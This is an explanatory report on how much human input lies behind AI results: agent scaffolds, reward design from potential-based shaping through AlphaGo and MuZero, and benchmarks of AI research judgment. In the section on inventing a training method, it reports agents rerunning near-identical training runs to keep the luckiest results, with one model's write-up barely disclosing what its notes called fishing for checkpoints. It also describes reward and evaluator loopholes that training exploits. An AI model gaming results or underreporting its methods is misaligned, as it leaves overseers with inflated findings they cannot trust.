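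Only the weaker models therefore needed the human-written code. The experiment covers one task with five repeats, and even the best models had some trouble with other tasks in the set. But this kind of test can show whether models stop needing a part of the scaffold as they improve.

An essential scaffold can also be simple. One of the three that Dan and colleagues compared, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single tool for running commands, and its developers describe it as a 100-line agent. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well in it as in scaffolds with special tools for reading, searching and editing files. For those models, the essential human contribution on this benchmark may have shrunk to a basic loop and a command line, which require almost no further human work per task once somebody has written them.

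### Scaffolds that AI helps to write

The designers of SWE-agent refined it by hand, but coding agents can now do much of this work. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code and run logs of earlier scaffolds, then writes a new version. The system tests that version, stores the results and repeats the process. *HARBOR* (2026) only searches for better settings and does not rewrite the scaffold's code.

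*HarnessFlow* (2026) builds a tree of scaffolds, each new one a revision of an earlier one, and uses test scores to guide which branches to develop. Across six benchmarks, the scaffolds it found averaged 10.89 points higher than a plain scaffold and 3.95 points higher than those from *Meta-Harness*. They also cost less to run than every hand-built scaffold in the comparison.

Researchers can no longer treat a scaffold's effect as a measure of human work. Suppose a plain scaffold written by people raises a score by 20 points, and an automated search then adds another 10. Removing the finished scaffold would lower the score by 30 points, but people wrote only the part responsible for 20. The last 10 can't be credited entirely to AI either, because people set up the search, supplied the practice tasks and decided what counted as a good score. *HarnessFlow* works only where an automatic grader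 is available. Automation has therefore removed some of the labour of building scaffolds, but people still decide how success is tested.

To divide the credit more carefully, developers would have to record who wrote each part of a scaffold and how many hours people spent on the search, including failed attempts. They should also test the resulting scaffold on tasks not used in the search, since it can become closely adapted to one benchmark. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well coding agents can improve an existing system's scaffold using feedback from its runs. Better scores on such a test would mean that models need less human help with tools, though people would still have chosen the system and the feedback.

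### What benchmark rules allow

Benchmarks differ in how much they restrict scaffolds. Teams can enter SWE-bench Verified with almost any scaffold, and 34 of the 166 runs that Bulut analysed have no named model. Terminal-Bench 2.0 also accepts different scaffolds, but it runs every entry through the same evaluation software and has a reference scaffold for comparison. SWE-bench Pro has a leaderboard on which every model uses the same standard scaffold.

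For their main results, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own scaffolds and the other models in mini-swe-agent. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9%, but these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the model. The paper rightly reports them as scores for whole systems.

Using one scaffold for every model is the obvious remedy, but it favours models that happen to suit that scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues would allow either one fixed scaffold or several scaffolds tried with every model, provided any scaffold used is public. Bulut recommends running each new model in a reference scaffold and a few strong models in each new scaffold. This would require far fewer runs than testing every combination and would fix the main weakness of the SWE-bench data.

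These rules would help separate the model from the scaffold, but they wouldn't show how much knowledge of the tasks people had built into the scaffold. One of τ-bench's scaffolds shows the model worked examples, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues note that another team excluded that scaffold from a leaderboard after finding that its examples overlapped with the test questions. Even without such overlap, a scaffold can contain a lot of advice about one kind of task. To measure dependence on human framing, a benchmark could require teams to finish their scaffold before seeing any of the tasks, and score each model a second time in a general-purpose scaffold. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on software repair, the two scores might have been close to the 68% it got in SWE-agent and the 34% it got in the general-purpose scaffold.

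## Reward design: who defines success

An automated search for better scaffolds works only because someone has given it a score to raise. The same is true of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. People separately decide what counts as success, such as winning a game, and what signal the system gets along the way, such as a point for every captured piece. Software has begun to take over writing the signals, but people still mostly define success.

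### Paying for the goal or for the steps

A reward for the final result alone is hard to get wrong, but it can be very hard to learn from. For example, an agent might start in one corner of a 5×5 grid and have to reach the opposite corner. Each move earns −1, and the best routes take eight moves, for a total of −8. An agent that picks randomly among the available moves takes about 85 moves on average to get there. Until then, it gets −1 whichever way it goes.

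Giving the agent 3 extra points for each step towards the goal lets it collect points forever without reaching the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain a point every two moves by shuttling between the same two squares. Researchers made this mistake in 1998 with a program that was learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

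Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor, γ, is how much a point received one step later is worth now. Adding F to the reward never changes which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best. It lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy rank highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

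In the grid, γ is 1, and a natural potential is minus the number of moves left to the goal. A step forward then scores −1 + 1 = 0 and a step back scores −1 − 1 = −2, so moving back and forth loses points. An eight-move route totals 0 instead of −8, and a ten-move route totals −2 instead of −10. Every route to the goal gains the same 8 points, so the best routes stay the best. But an agent that compares only its next moves can now reach the goal in eight moves instead of wandering for 85.

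The shaping saves all this searching because whoever wrote the potential already knew the distance from every square to the goal, and those distances give the solution. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the potential were the true long-run value of each state, but nobody has those values until they have solved the problem, so in practice people estimate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected, so a person had already divided the task into stages. A bad estimate can slow learning, but it can't change the best policy.

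Shaping is therefore easy to miss when measuring how much humans contributed to a result. Two fully trained agents may behave identically even though one had a great deal of human help. The help affects how much training an agent needs, or whether it learns the task at all in the available time.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In the board game Go, a reward based only on who wins is almost ideal, because a computer can apply the rules and determine the winner instantly. DeepMind's AlphaGo used this reward, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

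That reward contains no advice on how to play, so AlphaGo got its advice from people. It first trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against itself. It chose moves with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The search relied partly on fast practice games, which it played out using simple patterns. DeepMind removed human input from the programs that followed.

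| Program | Human input removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | (starting point) | Beat the European champion 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made features, fast practice games | Beat AlphaGo Master, a strong version trained with human games, 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Use of the board's symmetry, tuning of the search for each game | Beat an early AlphaGo Zero 60–40, and also beat leading chess and shogi programs |
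| MuZero (2019) | The rules of the game inside the search | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set records on Atari video games |

In the best-known result in the sequence, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The score is a poor measure of how much the human games had helped, because DeepMind had also redesigned the neural network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the new design separately in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. One change added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and another added about 600 more. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about 75% of games. In the final tournament, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 1,446 points above the older version's, so better network design could account for most of the gap.

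The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because Master used the same network design and learning method but also had human games and features. DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to imitate human moves. This copy was stronger at first, but the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours, despite being worse at predicting human experts' moves. In Go, human examples evidently helped the program early on but weren't necessary.

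People did, however, design AlphaGo Zero's search. Without any lookahead, its network had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program.

AlphaZero used the same method for three games, though each game needed its own training run. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that it lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish. They also replaced their structured encoding of chess and shogi moves with a flat list. Training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical, so the human-designed structure had contributed little. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that game-playing software could be both general and strong.

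When AlphaZero looked ahead, a simulator worked out each new position, listed the legal moves and recognised when the game was over. MuZero had to learn to predict the consequences of its moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero played Go as well with its learned model as with a perfect simulator, even when it searched for 10 seconds a move after training with searches of about 0.1 seconds. It still received the legal moves for the actual position on the board and the result of every game.

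### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) argued that this was badly overstated. DeepMind had built in the tree search, the rules, the structure of the board and convolution. Convolution is a network design that detects the same pattern anywhere on the board. Most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, and one was the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten. Marcus concluded that the program's success showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

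Marcus suspected that DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had no built-in rules or tree search, would have failed at Go. He thought DeepMind would probably need more built-in machinery than either its Atari system or its Go system had to handle both Atari and board games.

MuZero handled both within two years, with no rules in its search. That answers the claim about rules well, but the claim about machinery less well. MuZero kept the convolution and the tree search, and DeepMind added a network for predicting what happens next. This replaced knowledge of particular games with more general machinery for learning, which Marcus could fairly count as building in more. People also still adjusted some settings, such as the number of simulations per move, which was 800 for board games and 50 for Atari. I think Marcus was right that the programs always had some built-in structure, but the sequence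 is still strong evidence that people can remove game-specific knowledge without making a program worse.

His warning about generality has held up better. He argued that success at two-player games with no hidden information doesn't show that the same methods will work elsewhere. One reason is that DeepMind always kept the exact test for winning. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, and software scored every one. If a person had needed a minute to judge each game, judging them all would have taken over 400 working years. The Atari games also came with a score that their designers had written. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems" such as protein folding, but people have to supply that structure before the techniques can be used.

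### How well people write rewards

Most tasks don't come with a score, so people have to write one, and even specialists are bad at it. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a tiny world. The agent has to keep itself fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners.

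The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, but 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy did not perform the task they had in mind. They tended to use the numbers to rate how good each situation was, whereas the agent adds up its reward over time.

Suppose an expert gives 1 point for each step when the agent is fed, 0.9 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. Each grade is reasonable for its situation, but the agent can score more by standing next to the water and drinking for all 200 steps than by walking back and forth to eat.

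Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their rewards to the learning method or settings they had chosen, so the rewards worked less well with others. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared 5,196 possible rewards for the same task. When they changed the settings, the new ranking of the rewards was largely unrelated to the old one. How good a reward appears therefore depends partly on the learner it is used with.

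Reward tuning can confound ablations. If someone tunes a reward for a complete system and then removes a component, performance may fall only because the reward no longer suits the remaining components.

### Rewards that a model writes

*Eureka* (2023) handed the trial and error of reward design to a language model. People supply a description of the task, the code of the simulated environment and a fitness function, which measures how well a trained agent does the task. The model writes several reward programs, and the system evaluates each one with the fitness function. The system adds the best reward and feedback on its results to the prompt, and the model writes a new batch. After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the best reward it has found.

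Repeated testing is necessary because the model's first attempt may not run, or may run and teach the wrong thing. The researchers could have improved that attempt by writing hints for each task into the prompt, but they rejected this because they wanted to remove human work that grows with the number of tasks.

People still have to write the fitness function. In the world with food and water, it would count the steps on which the agent was fed, which is much easier than choosing four numbers that make an agent learn quickly. For a robot that has to tidy a room, writing the fitness function could be the hard part. *Eureka* therefore automates reward design only where somebody can already measure success.

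### AlphaEvolve and the scoring program

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, searches directly for code that scores well, without a separate agent. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, explains that a user begins with a plain-language description of the problem and a starting program, usually a naive solution. The user also typically supplies the evaluator, a program that scores each candidate.

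AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle. It puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt, a language model writes modified versions, and the evaluator runs and scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to software for computing on encrypted data, adds that only top-ranking programs that work correctly go back into the pool. The selection also preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the evaluator determining which programs survive.

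Lenat's battle simulator did the same job for Eurisko, which found loopholes in the rules of the war game. An evaluator can have loopholes too. Suppose a user wants to fit 20 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The evaluator checks that no two circles overlap and returns the sum. If the user forgets to add a check that the circles stay inside the square, the search will favour huge circles that stick out of it.

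A correct evaluator may still fail to guide the search. If it returned 1 for a new record and 0 for everything else, nearly all the early programs would score 0, leaving the search with no more guidance than the agent wandering the grid. The sum of the radii works better because a slight improvement gets a slightly higher score. For many problems, nobody knows in advance which partial score will lead towards a solution, so the user has to define success and shape the search in the same code.

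*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent "significant effort over many months" discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw the system's output. A fair count of human hours would include this work, although AlphaEvolve deserves some of the credit for exposing the gaps.

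### Training tasks that a model proposes

AlphaGo Zero generated its own opponents, but people had chosen the game. *Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further by having a language model write its own training tasks. All the tasks concern short computer programs. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and then sorts the list, so that the input (3, 1) gives the output (2, 6). This yields three kinds of task:

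- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees examples of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program.

Training starts with a small stock of tasks that the model itself generates. To propose a new deduction or abduction task, the model looks at a few earlier examples and writes a program and an input. The system runs the program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. A program that picks a random number, for instance, would fail because its task has no fixed answer. If the program passes, the system records the output and stores the task. For induction, the model takes an existing program and writes a description and several new inputs, and the system runs the program to get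 the outputs.

The model then tries to solve the stored tasks, and a program checks its answers by running code. For the abduction task above, (1, 3) is as good an answer as (3, 1), because both give (2, 6). Training adjusts the model to do better in later rounds, without anyone having to write questions or mark answers.

"Zero data" needs much the same qualification as "tabula rasa", because the method starts with a model already trained on a large amount of human text. People also chose the three kinds of task, the programming language and the tests that a proposal must pass. Most importantly, they chose a subject in which running the code verifies every answer. A proposer also needs a reward that discourages endless trivial tasks, so somebody has to define what makes a task worth proposing. Lenat did this for AM with his rules about what was interesting.

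The model does formulate problems here, in the limited sense that it gives each one a definite form and an answer that software can check. But it can only formulate problems of this kind. It couldn't propose finding out why a company's customers are leaving, for example, because no program can compute the answer. Self-proposed tasks are therefore good evidence that people no longer need to write every exercise, but weak evidence that a model can turn an open situation into a problem worth solving.

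### Swapping who writes the reward

The most direct way to measure the human contribution to a reward is to replace a human-written reward with a machine-written one and keep everything else fixed. A third agent, trained only on the final test of success, provides the baseline. The share of the human benefit that the machine-written reward recovers is then

(machine-written − baseline) / (human-written − baseline)

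Suppose the success rate is 10% for the baseline, 70% with the human-written reward and 64% with the machine-written one. The machine-written reward recovers 54 of the 60 percentage points gained with the human-written one, or 90%. If the human-written reward does no better than the baseline, the ratio is meaningless. The results of Booth and colleagues suggest this could happen fairly often.

For a fair comparison, both sides need the same number of attempts, since a system that tests 80 rewards has a large advantage over a person who tests five. The researchers should repeat the experiment with several learning methods, because a reward that suits only one of them may win by luck. They also need a separate test for the final scores, since the fitness function *Eureka* uses to choose among rewards isn't an independent measure. It would be better to use new environments and have people check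 whether the agent is doing what the original request intended.

This experiment measures only who can write a better training signal. To measure who can define success, researchers could give a model an ordinary request and have it write the evaluator. They would run AlphaEvolve once with that evaluator and once with an expert's, then ask other experts to judge the solutions without knowing which evaluator was used for each. They should also count the hours people spent on each evaluator, including time correcting the model's. If the model's evaluator led to equally good solutions with little correction, the model would have defined success, a job that people did in AlphaGo Zero, *Eureka* and *Absolute Zero*.

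## How well AI formulates research problems

Writing a good test of success is only one part of formulating a research problem. Somebody also has to choose a question worth answering, turn it into one that evidence can settle, decide what to try next, and notice if the question was a mistake.

Suppose a team trains a model to be more polite and finds that its arithmetic scores have dropped. Choosing a worthwhile question means deciding whether to investigate this or another of the team's puzzles. To make the question testable, the team might train several copies on different amounts of polite text and give each the same arithmetic test. Choosing the next experiment could mean deciding whether to add more polite text or change its subject. The question could also be wrong, if the grading script failed to parse answers that began with "Certainly!" and the model's arithmetic had not actually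 worsened.

*TastyBench*, a project on measuring research judgment, compares choosing problems and spotting interesting anomalies to picking which mountain to climb, and designing experiments and interpreting their results to choosing how to climb it. Researchers have measured the second pair of skills much better than the first.

### Choosing a worthwhile question

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether a model can tell which of two research proposals is better. It has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals for AI safety experiments, and the right answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that a human expert gets 77% of the pairs right, and guessing would get about 50%. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, got 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. With so few pairs, luck could easily move a score by 10 points either way, so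 the 60% may be little better than guessing.

The answer key is uncertain too. The experts agreed very little at first and revised their scores after discussion. The key records their preferences, not which projects succeeded, so a model could lose marks for spotting a good project that the experts had underrated.

Ratings of research ideas can change once the projects are carried out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Before execution, reviewers had rated the AI ideas as more novel. After execution, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher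 on many measures. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop is out of date, but the study is still a good reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas.

There is even less evidence about conjectures. The generalization of an Erdős problem that Gemini Deep Think proposed is a single success and doesn't show how many dull or false proposals a mathematician would have to read to find a good one. A proper test would collect every conjecture a model makes on a topic, mix in conjectures from mathematicians, and ask experts who don't know the source of each which ones they would spend a month working on. Counting the true ones wouldn't be enough, because a program can generate any number of true but pointless statements.

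### Turning a topic into a testable question

The AI Scientist is a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the system's manuscripts entered blind review and one passed. Because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, three average submissions would have had about a 97% chance of getting at least one accepted. The result shows that the system can turn an idea into a presentable experiment, but not that its questions were unusually good.

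Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, notes that in demonstrations like this one, people chose the research area and selected which outputs to show. Fujimura's system instructs a coding agent to find a question by starting from recent technologies, looking for problems in other fields that they might help with, screening its candidates for known kinds of failure, and getting a critique from a different model. In all five full runs, the agent went from a question to a revised paper with no research input from people, using only a laptop for the computation.

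People still influenced the questions. During 13 development runs, Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that set the research area, and large shifts in the agent's topics coincided with these changes. A person then used these trials to choose the system's research area, a new technology applied to a societal problem. This human input was tiny in words and hours, but it may have determined what the papers were about. Fujimura could test this by running the agent many times with the same wording and checking whether its topics vary less than when the wording changes.

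The quality of the five papers is also uncertain. AI reviewers that read only the papers rated them at or near workshop level. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* warns that one such reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, can't be trusted on its own. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, it recommended accepting early drafts, but human experts firmly rejected the final papers.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues is the most careful test so far of whether an agent can take a research question and work out how to answer it. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that a model for tables of numbers has previously handled. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8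 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers also wrote the questions for the agents, without hinting at promising approaches, and then reviewed the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also turned the questions into sensible hypotheses, which both reviewers said resembled their own early ideas.

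The agents' weakness was designing tests that could settle the hypotheses. They rejected their best ideas after trying them on small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples. In the project on detecting changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" and gave the paper 1 out of 6. The other paper got a 2 from its reviewer, and both scores were clear rejections.

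These reviewers had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsh. But the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections, so bias is unlikely to explain much of the result.

### Choosing the next experiment

The strongest evidence of research ability concerns experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. They keep those eight tasks secret, but they published the instructions for another task that they left out of the test. In it, the researcher gets a large pool of raw web text in nine languages and must choose which documents to train a small model on. To keep coding skill out of the comparison, the model or expert only describes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, running on Opus 4.8,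 carries out the experiments for everyone.

Each attempt could use one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that developers use to train models, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently the researcher used that time:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. When two attempts end with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one.

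Claude Opus 5.5's figure was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was demanding for the model because Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, about three per task, and used only the best human attempt at each task, while the model's figure averages all of its runs. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. However, the experts couldn't use AI to help them design experiments or interpret the results, which many researchers now do.

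The multiplier measures how much sooner a model reaches a given score, which can differ greatly from how much better its results are. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that is always 0.05 ahead reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 5% higher. This may be why the two trends in TasteVal differ so much. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

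Hardly any of this progress came from new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Most of the weaker ones tuned a known recipe, and most of the stronger ones combined known components. None contained an important part that was missing from the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this result doesn't show that the models lack a creative ability that experts have. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known components, 20% tuned a recipe and 8% changed a component. Forty hours on one GPU is probably too little for anyone to invent much, so TasteVal can't show whether experts would have an advantage in longer projects.

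Another company, Prime Intellect, also found that models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but it saw no fundamentally new methods from them. Its agents had struggled to come up with new ideas in earlier tests, possibly because they concentrated on other people's published code changes. Cutting off their internet access didn't solve the problem, although the models could still draw on what they remembered from training.

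TasteVal also found a weakness in how models interpret results. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. In the arithmetic example, a researcher who skipped this check might spend weeks trying to explain a drop that was due to chance.

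All eight tasks came with a reliable score that the models could check as they worked. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models with the score hidden, so the models had to decide for themselves how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could see the score. Still, the drops suggest that a good part of the models' efficiency depended on people having defined success for them.

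Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and found public datasets to match. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. So current models can write a test of success when they have to, and the newer of these two seems to do it better.

### Noticing that the question was wrong

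Kirgis and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether agents change course. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then never changed its approach, with more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, said that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had many of the same problems.

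It is less clear what the agents would have done if allowed to stop. They had to produce a paper, which may have led them to write up a negative result. Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents did better when allowed to do nothing, and that option would be easy to test here.

This study also can't show whether an agent would notice a bad question, because both questions were good ones that people had already answered. The agents failed to recognise that an approach was wrong, which is a narrower failure. To test the broader ability, researchers could mix sound questions with ones that rest on a mistake, such as a faulty grading script, and count how often an agent objects to each kind. Without the sound questions, an agent that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

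The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a different approach, tried by Anthropic. The company took real sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and tested the model's judgment at moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The cases are realistic, but selecting them this way favours the model. Suppose researchers choose well 90% of the time and the model chooses well 60% of the time, whatever the situation. On a test made only of the researchers' mistakes, the model scores 60% and the researchers score zero, yet replacing them with the model would make the research much worse. A fair comparison would need a random sample of decisions, including those the researchers got right.

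### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests several of these abilities in one project. Two agents had to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times as many as in TasteVal.

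On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the method slowing down training and counted only the permitted part of it. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned it. Anyone relying on the write-ups would have overestimated both methods, so people still had to check the work.

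Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but this helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 started to build it too, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents also dropped their most promising ideas early, after weak tests, but then kept working on papers that weren't going to succeed. In both studies, the agents were bad at judging how much a negative result should count against an idea.

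GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% score compares it with one good human result, not with a typical human researcher. Epoch chose SDPO because it was a published method that worked, and most attempts to invent a training method never get that far. Perhaps most human teams given the same 3,000 GPU-hours would have scored under 15% too. The agents didn't match SDPO, but comparing them with typical researchers would require giving some researchers the same task.

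### Why good experimenters can be poor researchers

TasteVal seems to conflict with the other two studies, since a model that chooses experiments better than experts might be expected to do good research. The tests differ in several ways that help explain the apparent conflict.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's invention test | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who posed the question | People | People | People |
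| Measure of success | A score the model can check as it works | Performance of the trained model | Review by human experts |
| Budget | 40 GPU-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours | Six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing |
| Compared with | Best expert attempt under the same limits | One successful published method | Standards of a leading conference |
| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient | 15% of the gain | 2 out of 6 |

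Some of the difference is due to the models, since Opus 5.5 is newer than any of the agents in the main experiments of the other two studies. But newer models can't explain all of it, because Opus 4.8 took part in two of the studies with very different results. On TasteVal, it was roughly level with the best expert attempts (0.84 times as efficient, interval 0.45 to 1.78), but in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, experts clearly rejected both of its papers.

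A more important difference is that in TasteVal, the model can tell from its score which choice of documents is better, and combining known techniques is usually enough to make progress. In an open project, the agent also has to decide what evidence would answer the question and whether its dataset is good enough. If it gets these wrong, its answer will be useless however efficiently it chooses experiments. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments competently, but on data that couldn't support their conclusions.

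Epoch's test is somewhere in between. The agents had a clear score, which they could raise a little by exploiting random variation, but known techniques weren't enough to match SDPO. This suggests that agents face at least two separate obstacles, the lack of a score and the need for an idea that tuning won't supply. A larger study could vary the two independently by giving agents some questions that known techniques can answer, with the score hidden, and others that need a new idea, with the score visible.

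None of the three tests measures problem selection, because people chose the question in all of them. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this. They also note that using their results in forecasts means assuming that the unmeasured parts of research judgment improve as fast as the measured part, though nobody has shown that they do.

### How often people step in

AI companies have a lot of evidence about human involvement because their own researchers use agents every day. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that, according to Google DeepMind's October 2026 figures, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Anthropic's figure sounds much lower. The Decoder reports that, according to the company, people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions".

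These figures could both describe the same way of working, because one counts changes and the other counts decisions. If people make a fraction p of the decisions, scattered at random, and each code change involves n decisions, then

share of changes with at least one human decision = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 5% and n is 41, people contribute to 88% of the changes. This shows that neither company's figure means much unless we know what that company counted. We can't conclude that the two figures agree, because real decisions aren't randomly distributed and the companies may work very differently.

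It also matters which decisions make up the 5%. Someone who decides once a week what the agents should work on may make one decision in a thousand and still set the direction of the research. *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, describes this division of labour, in which AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

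Kirgis and colleagues recorded each time they intervened. They fixed a software fault, gave the agents another 24 hours and asked for a more readable paper. None of this told the agents how to answer their questions, and the papers failed. Few interventions can therefore mean either that an agent didn't need help or that it needed help and didn't get any. Google DeepMind's 88% is also ambiguous, because people may steer a change out of habit or because company rules require it, even when the agent doesn't need help. To measure how much steering contributes, a company could leave a random sample of low-risk changes to agents alone and have reviewers compare them with steered changes without knowing which were which.

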